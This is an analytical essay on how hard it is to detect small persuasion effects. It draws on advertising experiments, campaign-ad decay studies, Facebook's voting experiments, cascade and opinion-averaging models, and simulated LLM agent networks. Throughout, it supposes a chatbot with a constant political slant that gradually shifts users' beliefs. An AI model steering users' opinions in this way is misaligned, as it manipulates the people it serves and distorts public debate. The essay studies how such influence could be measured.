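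Analysts try to remove such differences by comparing people who are alike in every way they can measure. Gordon and colleagues tested how well this works at Facebook, whose records are about as detailed as any advertiser could hope for. For each of the 663 experiments, they set aside the control group and used only people who were eligible to see the ad. In the median experiment, about 23% of these people never saw it. They compared viewers with non-viewers, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond.

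They used two methods. Matching compares viewers with non-viewers who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning estimates both that chance and each person's chance of buying, and uses the two estimates to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the share of its viewers who took some action.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
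| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment usually improved on the raw comparison, but not by nearly enough. Dividing every estimate by a fixed number wouldn't correct the error either, because its size and even its direction varied. In one group of campaigns whose true lift for middle steps was around 56%, the median estimate from double machine learning was 23%. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023) report that in an earlier comparison of 15 Facebook campaigns, all the methods tried misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three in half of the campaigns.

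Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on an auction held each time they open a page, and on rival bids and predictions that change from moment to moment. Facebook does not keep all of this information. People who see an ad also tend to spend more time online, and they buy more online regardless of which ads they see.

A study of chatbots would face similar problems if it compared the beliefs of users and non-users. Suppose the two groups differed by 0.1 SD before anyone used a chatbot, and statistical controls removed 90% of that difference. The remaining 0.01 SD would be as large as the nudge the study was trying to measure. A bigger sample would only make the error look more certain. With five million people in each group, the standard error is about 0.0006 SD, so the false effect would be about 16 standard errors from zero.

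### Search ads at eBay

Economists at eBay tested the search ads on which the company was spending heavily. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. People click on search ads when they already intend to buy, so clicks and sales rise together whether or not the ads cause the sales.

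The clearest case was ads shown to people who searched for "eBay" along with a product. These ads had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay stopped paying for them, most of the people who would have clicked on an ad clicked on the free link to eBay instead.

The economists switched off the ads in randomly chosen parts of the country for searches that did not mention eBay. According to Lewis and Rao, who discuss a 2013 draft, the ads raised total sales by an estimated 0.44% (95% confidence interval −0.77% to 1.66%). That estimate implies a 68% loss on the money spent, while the top of the interval implies a 16% profit. Lewis and Rao put the scale of the experiment at tens of millions of dollars in sales or spending, yet the result was too imprecise to show whether the ads made or lost money. Because the experiment randomised regions rather than individuals, it had far fewer independent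 units than customers.

The ads attracted some new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks from frequent customers who would have bought anyway. Zaller's model suggests that chatbots would similarly persuade their heaviest political users least.

### Television ads for 288 brands

A study of 288 large consumer brands found that television advertising affected sales much less than earlier published research had suggested. Economists usually express this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% increase in advertising. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) applied one method to all the brands, whether or not the results were interesting, and found a median elasticity of 0.014 and a mean of 0.023. Earlier reviews had put the average above 0.15. A company that doubled its advertising would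 sell about 11% more at an elasticity of 0.15, but only about 1% more at 0.014.

Shapiro and colleagues relied on chance variation in when and where ads ran, rather than on randomised experiments. Companies often buy television time in bulk and months ahead, so the exact week and place of an ad is partly a matter of chance. The median elasticity was 0.030 without controls. It fell to 0.015 once they allowed for some stores and seasons always having higher sales, and stayed close to that under further checks. Companies evidently advertise where and when their products already sell well. A second method, which compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets, gave almost the same median.

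Two thirds of the brands had estimates not significantly different from zero. Shapiro and colleagues argue that low power does not explain this, because the estimates clustered even closer to zero among brands with at least a 50% chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05. That is good evidence that not many brands had an undetected elasticity of 0.05. But an elasticity of 0.014 is less than a third as large and could easily go undetected in any one brand. The average across all 288 brands is much more informative than most of the individual estimates. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot slants the same way across topics could likewise learn more from many topics together than from any one, provided they decide in advance which direction counts as the slant.

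Experiments in the 1980s that randomised ads among cable households gave an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products. Television advertising may have become less effective since then, which would explain part of the gap from the earlier reviews. Selective publication probably explains much of the rest, since a small effect usually reaches significance in a small study only if it is overestimated.

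For more than 80% of the brands, the advertising in a typical week appeared to lose money. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may start with too much faith in advertising, or may fear for their careers if they show that their own campaigns failed. Few companies run the experiments that could correct managers' beliefs. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) list some of the reasons: platforms make experiments technically difficult, companies see a control group as a waste of potential customers, and they believe statistical adjustment has made experiments unnecessary.

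### How beliefs differ from sales

Beliefs are easier to measure than sales in one important respect, because people's answers are fairly stable. Without earlier information about its 2,566 participants, the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues would have had a standard error of about 0.039 SD instead of 0.018. If the whole improvement came from that information, R² was about 0.8, twice the highest value Lewis and Rao got from past purchases. Asking several questions on the same topic also helps, because careless or arbitrary answers to single questions partly cancel out.

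Lengthening an experiment also adds less noise to survey results than to sales totals. Sales totals accumulate noise every week, whereas a survey after six months measures the belief a person holds at that point, including any change that has built up. However, earlier answers become less useful as time passes, which reduces this advantage.

The main disadvantage is cost. A shop records purchases automatically, but researchers have to find people and usually pay them to answer questions. At an illustrative $5 per survey, an experiment on a 0.01 SD effect would cost about $1.6 million if it surveyed 157,000 people per arm once. Surveying people both before and after would reduce the cost to about $630,000, because each arm would need only 31,400 people, but that is still high for an academic study. An AI company could randomise its users as cheaply as Facebook does, but it would still have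 to pay people to answer the surveys.

People can also refuse to answer, and even a small difference in who drops out can bias the result. Suppose an irritating chatbot drives away an extra 2% of the treatment group, and those people's views are half a standard deviation below the average. The average among those who remain rises by 0.01 standard deviations, although nobody has changed their mind. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match, which shoppers have no reason to do. Random assignment does not prevent either problem, and recruiting more people does not reduce either bias.

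## Campaign advertising and how fast persuasion fades

Political campaigns resemble a slanted chatbot more closely than retailers do, because they try to change opinions. Pollsters can survey voters every day, so researchers have measured how much campaign messages change opinions and how long the changes last. Most of the effect disappears within days. A small part may last much longer, and that part would matter most in a population exposed to the same slant for years.

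### Three weeks of ads in Texas

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let four political scientists randomise much of its early advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the experiment used about $2 million of television and radio ads. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets, the researchers randomly chose when the ads would start and how much television time the campaign would buy. The main ad showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud of Texas.

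Every day for about three weeks, interviewers polled random samples of voters in each market without mentioning the ads. On any day, the researchers could compare markets where the ads were running with markets where they had not yet started.

The maximum volume of television ads improved Perry's standing by about 6 percentage points, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. On average, Perry stood 4.7 points higher in weeks when the ads aired, but they had almost no effect on opinion the week after (−0.17 points). Radio ads had no significant effect. The maximum volume of television ads cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter won over, but little of that gain would have remained a week or two later.

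The experiment could not show that the effect vanished. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.95 to 2.61 points for the later estimate. If a tenth of the original effect had lasted, or about half a point, detecting it reliably would have required roughly 60 times as much data.

### How quickly ads wear off

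Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how fast the effects of ads fade in ordinary campaigns. They used interviews with about 12,000 Americans from the last two months of the 2000 presidential race, and records of the ads that had run in each person's area over the previous six weeks. If old ads still mattered, people in areas with heavy Bush advertising a month earlier should have favoured Bush more than similar people elsewhere.

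By one estimate, half of an ad's effect was gone after about four days and 5 to 10% was left after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, ads had about five times as much effect on the day they ran, but half of it was gone within one or two days. No effect was measurable after about five days, although few of these candidates advertised early enough for a lasting effect to show up.

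These campaigns chose where to advertise and often sent canvassers to the same places, so the estimates are less reliable than those from a randomised experiment. Hill and colleagues tried to adjust for this. It is reassuring that the presidential ads had no detectable effect on the 7% of people who watched no television news.

The estimated half-life also depends on the assumed shape of the decay curve. For the presidential data, it is 11 days if an effect loses a fixed fraction every day, as in the adstock formula, and 2 days if the effect falls steeply and then flattens. The second curve fits slightly better and is consistent with simple comparisons between recent and older ads.

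Persuasion that lasts only a few days can still change votes. Using county election results from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that seeing an ad on the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect as seeing one during the previous six weeks. This favours whoever advertises last. In the 2010 race for governor of California, Meg Whitman outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million, mostly on summer advertising, and led until mid-September. She lost badly once Brown began to spend. A chatbot with a constant slant would not have the problem of advertising too early, because some of its conversations would always be recent.

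### Survey experiments and field experiments

Texans saw Perry's ads ten months before the general election, and one campaign is a narrow basis for a forecast. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed random groups of Americans either current campaign ads or a car insurance commercial, and questioned them immediately afterwards.

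The 49 ads tested moved ratings of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.014 SD, but the standard error was just as large, so the true effect could be zero. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. According to a later *Errata*, the largest effect in the intended direction in any single week was 0.43 points, almost nine times the average. Another ad seemed to backfire by nearly 0.5 points. Chance could produce most of this variation in experiments of this size.

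Kalla and Broockman collected 40 existing field experiments in which campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassing or ads, and added nine of their own. In the existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed votes by an average of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800.

That average is less reliable than the number of experiments suggests. A meta-analysis gives more weight to precise studies, and judging by the published intervals, one mail experiment gets about 70% of it. The other experiments alone would average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2.

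Chance alone could therefore explain the difference between 0.7 points in the survey experiments and 0.13 in the field. There are also good reasons to expect larger effects in survey experiments. Participants have to sit through the ad, whereas people at home can look away or throw out the leaflet. Kalla and Broockman allowed for this where they could by estimating the effect on people the campaign reached. Survey experimenters also ask their questions within minutes, before much of the effect can fade.

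Kalla and Broockman put most emphasis on how long before the election voters are contacted. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months ahead and researchers measured the effect immediately, it averaged about 2 points, though the confidence interval just includes zero. In the few experiments with a later survey, the effect had disappeared. In Ohio in 2016, for example, canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 SD around the start of September. By election day the same voters showed no effect, and further canvassing in the autumn had no detectable effect on the Senate race, even immediately afterwards. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard both sides' arguments and fall back on their party.

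The 59 survey experiments only weakly support this explanation. Coppock and colleagues tested some ads in more than one week and found that they worked about equally well each time. But participants answered right after watching the ad, and they might have returned to their party's side a few days later.

Campaign contact had a larger effect in elections where voters could not rely on party labels. It moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). Many questions people might ask a chatbot, such as whether rent control works, resemble a ballot measure more than a choice between two presidential candidates.

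### Eight months of ads for two million people

Most field experiments test one or a few contacts. The pollster Mark Mellman compared this to feeding people one potato chip and checking whether their health changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose.

Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million over the eight months before the 2020 presidential election on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted voters in five closely contested states who seemed open to persuasion, and withheld the ads from a random control group. The analysis covers 1.7 million people in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group. Facebook could identify only about 60% of the treatment group, and those people received an average of 754 ad impressions, or about three a day.

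The ads had no clear effect on overall turnout (−0.06 points, standard error 0.12). But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those classed as leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference is only just significant, with a confidence interval from about zero to 1.4. These are intent-to-treat effects. If the other 40% of the treatment group saw none of the ads, the difference among people who saw them was about 1.2 points (0.7 / 0.6).

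The ads seem to have affected early voting most. The difference was 1.0 points in Biden's favour for early voting and 0.3 points in Trump's favour for in-person voting. Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the experiment's results from the original data and code. They also applied a causal forest, a machine-learning method for estimating how effects differ between people. This analysis gave larger effects, including a statistically significant one on overall turnout, so the original finding of no average effect may depend partly on the method.

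This is the most direct test so far of whether many small exposures add up, and their combined effect was very small. Three impressions a day for eight months produced a difference that was barely detectable in an experiment with two million people. However, Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe how people voted, and the ads may have changed minds without changing turnout. The control group had also seen plenty of other political advertising by the end of the campaign.

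An impression also involves very little exposure to the message. People clicked on about 1% of the promoted news stories, and only about half of the videos played for at least two seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot a question will usually read at least part of the answer, so one relevant conversation may have as much effect as many impressions.

### Persuasion that lasted

The best-known exception to rapid fading is deep canvassing, in which canvassers spend much of the conversation asking people about their own experiences. After Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people in December 2014, volunteers and staff from two LGBT organisations went door to door to reduce prejudice. In conversations of about ten minutes, they asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same way.

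Researchers recruited 1,825 voters for an apparently unrelated series of surveys. They randomly assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling, then followed up with the 501 who came to the door. The first conversation made voters feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale. Some of the effect remained in every survey, including the last one three months later.

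Six weeks after the visits, the researchers also showed everyone a television ad attacking laws like Miami's. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the group that had discussed transgender people still supported it more. At three months the ad's effect had disappeared, while the gap between the groups was still about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The evidence on the law is weaker than the evidence on feelings, because the gap appeared only after the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and at three months it was significant only by a one-sided test.

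Hill and colleagues think that persuasion lasts when people think hard about the message. People who think it through as it arrives update their overall opinion, which can remain after they forget the message. Those who pay little attention form an opinion only when asked, as in Zaller's account of survey answers, and an ad from last night comes to mind more easily than one from last month. In an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on attitudes to urban growth, only the people most inclined to think hard still held their new views three weeks later.

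New information may also help persuasion last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that a single opinion article moved readers' policy views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that an effect remained after a month. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and report that half of this effect faded over about ten days and the rest then held steady.

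*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises a simpler possibility, that only large effects last. Op-eds and deep canvassing fit that idea, but in Hill and colleagues' study, ads for governor and Congress had larger immediate effects than presidential ads and still faded faster.

Persuasion probably also lasts longer when people don't hear opposing arguments afterwards. Miami's voters were not in the middle of a campaign over the law, whereas Ohio's were about to hear two months of arguments from both parties. Canvassers spoke to people face to face in both places, so personal contact alone does not make persuasion last. A chatbot conversation can involve effort and new information, which help persuasion last, but on a prominent issue the user will soon hear the other side.

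### A curve with a lasting part

We can describe fading with a simple curve that has two parts. A share *L* of each effect lasts, and the rest halves every *h* days:

share left after *t* days = *L* + (1 − *L*) × 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Half the effect of presidential ads remains after four days. For the share left after six weeks, we use 8%, which is within Hill and colleagues' range. The curve matches both figures if *L* is 0.08 and *h* is about 3.5 days.

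They also simulated a presidential campaign in which one candidate's ads reached each household twice a day for six weeks and the opponent's reached it once a day. The advantage was worth 2.9 points on election day, about half of it from the final week's ads and half from the previous five weeks. The curve gives 49% for the final week's share, and this comparison is a check on the curve because we did not use the result to fit it.

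If people receive the same small push every day, the fast-fading part of the effect levels off after two or three weeks at about five times the effect of one push. The lasting part grows by only 8% of one push's effect each day, but it keeps growing. It overtakes the fast-fading part after about nine weeks and makes up 85% of the total after a year.

This assumes that the lasting part is permanent. Nobody knows whether it is, because Hill and colleagues' data go back only six weeks. The table shows how much the totals depend on this assumption, with each total given as a multiple of one day's effect.

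| Lasting part | After six weeks | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8%, halving every 90 days | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 8%, halving every year | 8 | 26 | 37 |
| 8%, permanent | 8 | 34 | 64 |
| 20%, permanent | 13 | 77 | 150 |

The three versions of the 8% curve give nearly the same total after six weeks, but after two years the largest total is four times the smallest. If each day's push were 0.001 SD, the two-year totals would range from 0.016 to 0.064 SD. Changing the half-life of the fast-fading part from 3.5 days to a week would add only about 0.005 SD. How much of an effect remains after six months or a year therefore matters far more to a forecaster than how quickly it falls in the first week.

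The totals also assume that every message works as well as the first, which is doubtful when the argument stays the same. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages did not persuade people more than one did, but their effect faded more slowly at first, with 83% of it remaining after a week, compared with 32% for a single message. After eight weeks, only 6 to 8% of people remained persuaded, however many messages they had received.

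Testing directly whether effects accumulate is very difficult. Baum and colleagues gave people partisan news articles about marijuana in one or both of two waves, a week apart, in an experiment that began with 7,385 participants. They found signs that the effect of a single article could last more than a week. But they concluded that an experiment large enough to show how a second article's effect depends on the first would be practically infeasible.

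## Facebook's 2010 voting message and effects that spread between people

Most experiments on campaign messages measure only the people contacted, so they miss any effects that spread to others. In 2010, Facebook ran a voting experiment large enough to look for effects on recipients' friends too. The estimated effect on friends was more than four times the effect on recipients, but it is far less certain than you might expect from a sample of 61 million people.

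### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed a reminder to vote to nearly every adult American who opened the site. Bond, Fariss and colleagues compared three randomly assigned groups in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). About 60 million people saw a "social message" with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message.

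The pictures made people slightly more likely to press the button (20.0% against 18.0%). To find out who actually voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than in the control group (standard error 0.17). The message without pictures had no measurable effect (0.00 points, standard error 0.28). So even the "direct" effect seems to have come from seeing what friends had done, which has no equivalent in a private conversation with a chatbot.

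Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote. The matched users came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the calculation is roughly 0.39% of 6.2 million, divided by 0.40. This estimate leaves out everyone whose records the researchers could not match. If the message worked equally well on all 60 million people who saw it, the direct effect was about 234,000 votes.

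### Influence or similarity

Friends tend to vote alike, but this is weak evidence that they influence each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Joey jumps and his friend Ian does too, Joey may have inspired him. Or a shared love of thrills may have made them friends and also led them both to jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

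Shalizi and Thomas show that if a hidden trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave, observational data cannot separate similarity from influence without strong assumptions. One-sided friendships do not remove this problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so researchers had hoped to detect it by testing whether Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence.

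Shared surroundings are the other main difficulty, according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017). A popular chatbot is part of many people's surroundings. If two friends use it and gradually adopt its slant, a researcher who tracked only their opinions could easily conclude that one had persuaded the other.

Random assignment solves both problems. Facebook chose at random whether Joey saw its message, so whether he saw it had nothing to do with what he and Ian had in common. If Joey's close friends voted more often when he saw the message, the message was the likely cause.

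### Estimating the effect on friends

The average user had 149 Facebook friends, many of them barely acquaintances. Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and called the top fifth "close friends", which gave the average user about ten. For each close friend who received the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends had no detectable effect. The effects of all close friends add up to about 1.8 percentage points per user, or 282,000 votes.

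To judge whether this could be chance, the researchers kept the network and everyone's votes as they were, reshuffled who had received the message, and recalculated the effect many times. In 95% of the reshuffles, the apparent effect per close friend was between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The observed effect was a little outside this range. If it is subject to about the same amount of noise, the true effect could be between about 0.05 and 0.40 points, or roughly 60,000 to 500,000 votes. The direct effect could be between about 9,000 and 110,000 votes. These ranges are too wide to show with much precision how many times larger the indirect effect was.

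The cutoff for counting friends as close adds to the uncertainty. Bond and colleagues call it arbitrary, and it selects exactly the two tenths of friendships in which the effect on voting was distinguishable from chance. If they chose it after seeing that pattern, the result is weaker evidence than it appears.

The total also requires a large extrapolation. Only 1% of users were in the control group, so about 90% of people with ten close friends had none in it, and almost nobody had more than one or two. The data can therefore show what happens when one close friend out of ten misses the message, but not what happens when all ten do. To get 282,000 votes, the researchers had to assume that each friend's effect simply adds to the others'. The true total is larger if the first few friends to see the message matter more than the tenth, and smaller if friends have an effect only when nearly all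 of them have seen it.

The comparison between the treatment and control groups also leaves out spillover, because almost all the close friends of people in the control group saw the message. If Bond and colleagues' estimate is right, those friends raised the control group's turnout by about 1.8 points, and recipients' turnout was about 2.2 points higher than it would have been if Facebook had shown no message. The comparison with the control group shows only 0.39 points of that increase. An experiment that randomised individual chatbot users would miss spillover in the same way, but one that randomised whole communities would capture most of it.

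### The 2012 follow-up

Facebook repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) separately tested two parts of the message, a banner at the top of the page and news feed stories about friends who had said they were voting. Of the 15 million users they matched to voting records, 96% were assigned to both and 1% to neither.

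Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both the banner and the news feed stories and 73.91% among people assigned to neither, a difference that could easily be chance. Controlling for whether people had voted in 2010 gave an effect of 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, while 99% of reshuffles gave a figure between −0.09 and 0.07. Friends' assignment to the news feed stories made no detectable difference.

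| | 2010 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect per close friend | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Close friends per person | about 10 | about 5 |
| Direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Indirect votes | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The follow-up supports the claim that the message affected friends, but the effect per friend was less than half as large. Some of the drop comes from counting people who did not log in on election day, and adjusting for them would raise the figure to about 0.15. Get-out-the-vote messages also usually work less well in presidential elections, when voters hear many of them. But Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of close friends, the top tenth instead of the top fifth, which should have made the effect per friend larger. The 2010 figure was probably somewhat too high, as estimates that only just reach significance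 often are.

### Cascades

If people who change their minds go on to persuade others, the effect can spread further than one step. Suppose each persuaded person persuades *R* others on average, each of those persuades another *R*, and so on. The total is

direct effect × (1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …) = direct effect / (1 − *R*)

as long as *R* is below 1. An *R* of 0.1 adds 11% to the direct effect, an *R* of 0.5 doubles it, and an *R* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the effect keeps spreading until it runs out of people to persuade.

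The voting experiments found 4.7 indirect votes for each direct one in 2010 and 2 in 2012, but these ratios probably don't measure *R*. If every new voter had brought in two more, who each brought in another two, turnout would have soared, and it did not. More likely, much of the effect on friends came from people who were going to vote anyway. About 12 million people pressed the "I Voted" button, and their friends could see it. Similarly, a chatbot user could pass on an argument without being persuaded by it, so the effect on other people need not be proportional to the effect on users.

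Records of what people share online give a more direct estimate of *R*. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how seven things spread, including news stories on Twitter, an online game and a paid phone service. They called each person who started independently a seed, and counted the seed and everyone who followed from it as one cascade. Between 73% and 96% of cascades never spread beyond the seed, and the average cascade contained 1.1 to 1.4 people. Since the average size is 1 / (1 − *R*), *R* was between about 0.1 and 0.3.

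For four of the seven, the researchers could not see who had influenced whom, so they credited each adoption to whichever friend had adopted first. This counts some adoptions as influence when the friends were merely similar, which makes *R* too high. The researchers may also have missed some spread by word of mouth. They thought such spread was rare for online products, but political opinions often spread in conversations that leave no record.

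Some things do spread widely. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, including the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves and nominated friends to do the same. *R* was about 1.8 for these cascades, but the researchers had chosen them for their size. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) found that only about one in a million items on Twitter became a viral hit. Even popular items mostly owed their reach to a single large broadcast, such as a post from an account with a huge following. A chatbot is already this kind of broadcaster, so most of its influence would probably come from its own conversations, and people repeating what it told them would add a modest amount.

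### When one contact is not enough

The cascade formula assumes that a single contact can persuade someone, which researchers call simple contagion. That is plausible for gossip or news of a job. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) contrasts it with complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several others have independently reinforced it. Complex contagion is more likely when adoption requires sacrifice or carries risk. Few people would join a strike, or voice an unpopular opinion at work, because one friend did.

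Complex contagion makes it much harder for an idea to spread from a few scattered people. Suppose someone has ten friends and will change their mind only if at least two of them hold a new view. If 1% of the population holds it, and holders are spread at random, the chance that at least two of the ten do is about 0.4%. Increasing the number of holders tenfold, to 10% of the population, raises that chance about 60-fold, to 26%.

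People who hold unusual views also tend to know each other, which helps complex contagion. Someone in a close-knit group may hear the same view from several friends, while news from outside usually comes from only one distant acquaintance. Networks that spread information quickly can therefore be poor at spreading behaviour.

Complex contagion may not protect the public from a slanted chatbot, because a popular chatbot can reach several members of the same group in the same week, whereas a rumour starts with a few people. Someone who then hears the same opinion from three friends may take it as independent confirmation, although all three got it from the chatbot. Complex contagion makes spillover smaller than the cascade formula implies when a slant reaches only a small minority of people, but it could make spillover larger when the slant reaches nearly everyone.

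### Opinion averaging with a common source

In both kinds of contagion, a person either changes or does not, which fits voting better than a belief shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation. In other models, opinions are positions on a scale, and people repeatedly move toward the average of the opinions around them. The statistician Morris DeGroot described the simplest of these models in 1974. In it, people give weight only to current opinions, and everyone in a connected population eventually agrees.

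The Friedkin–Johnsen model, one of many described in *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), allows for the lasting disagreement seen in real populations by giving each person a fixed private view that always pulls them back. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Noah Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that the model is the only one of its kind tested in a sustained series of experiments on people.

To add a chatbot, suppose everyone also listens to one source whose position never changes. Each person gives weight *a* to their fixed prior view. Of the remaining weight, a share *λ* goes to the source and the rest to other people:

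new opinion = *a* × prior view + (1 − *a*) × [*λ* × source + (1 − *λ*) × average of other people]

Opinions settle when the average stops changing from one round to the next. If everyone is equally influential, setting the new average equal to the old one and solving for it shows how much of the original gap between the public and the source has closed by then:

share of gap closed = (1 − *a*)*λ* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*λ*]

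Suppose the source gets only 1% of the remaining weight (*λ* = 0.01). If *a* is 0.2, the share is 0.008 / 0.208, or about 4%. If *a* is 0, the share is 0.01 / 0.01, or 100%, and the whole population ends up agreeing with the source. For a chatbot whose position is one standard deviation (SD) from the public's average, the forecast shift is about 0.04 SD in the first case and 1 SD in the second.

| Weight on the prior view (*a*) | Gap closed after 12 rounds | Gap closed eventually |
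| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 50% |
| 0 | 11% | 100% |

The forecast therefore depends on the assumption about anchoring, but a short study would do little to test it, because the last two rows of the table are almost identical after 12 rounds. Even with no anchor, full agreement takes a long time because the gap shrinks by only 1% each round. Closing half of it takes 69 rounds, or nearly six years if a round is a month.

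The averaging model has its own version of the cascade multiplier. With *a* at 0.2, the source alone closes 0.8% of the gap in the first round. People then influence each other, which raises the total to 3.8%, nearly five times as much. The cascade formula gives the same result if *R* is (1 − *a*)(1 − *λ*), the weight people give to each other. If *R* for beliefs were as low as in the online cascades, 0.1 to 0.3, *a* would have to be about 0.7 to 0.9, and the source would close less than half a percent of the gap. This is only a hint that the anchor is strong, because sharing a link differs from changing an opinion.

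The anchor is probably strongest in party politics, as the Ohio canvassing experiment suggests, and weaker on subjects people have barely thought about, such as how to regulate a new technology.

The anchor may also move. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which opinions settle, people adopt the result as their new private view, and the process starts again. In the example with *a* at 0.2, each period closes about 4% of the remaining gap, so ten periods close 32%. A forecaster would need to know how long people take to adopt a borrowed opinion as their own, which could be months or a generation.

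Out and colleagues also show that a source can move everyone if it never adjusts its opinion. If it adjusts to its neighbours' opinions as everyone else does, it counts as just one more person and raises the average by a tiny amount that shrinks as the population grows. When two equally biased sources pull in opposite directions, the shift depends on the share of people who follow one minus the share who follow the other. This difference is the net direction in the monthly formula.

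A chatbot hardly changes its position in response to any one user, so over a few months it resembles a fixed source. Over years, though, developers train new versions on text that people write, so public opinion can influence the chatbot too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models such a loop, in which an AI system computes a single signal from the population's current beliefs and feeds it back to everyone. If the system reported the average accurately, it would not move the average. But if it always added a small tilt, its position would keep moving ahead of the public's, and without an anchor, opinion would drift for as long as people kept listening to it.

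### Simulated networks of AI agents

Researchers can now replace the equations with language models that act as members of a network, reading and replying to each other's posts. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 such simulations on networks of 18 to 42 agents. One or two agents tried to persuade the rest about a policy, and the researchers measured every agent's opinion after each of ten rounds.

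When two persuaders competed, direct messages from the one arguing against the policy were associated with a total opinion shift of 0.22 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages passed on by other agents were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053, roughly a tenth as much. With only one persuader, neither route had a consistent effect. Competition also left the agents' average opinions close to the underlying model's answer when asked about the policy on its own, so these final opinions reflect the model's training and are not evidence about voters.

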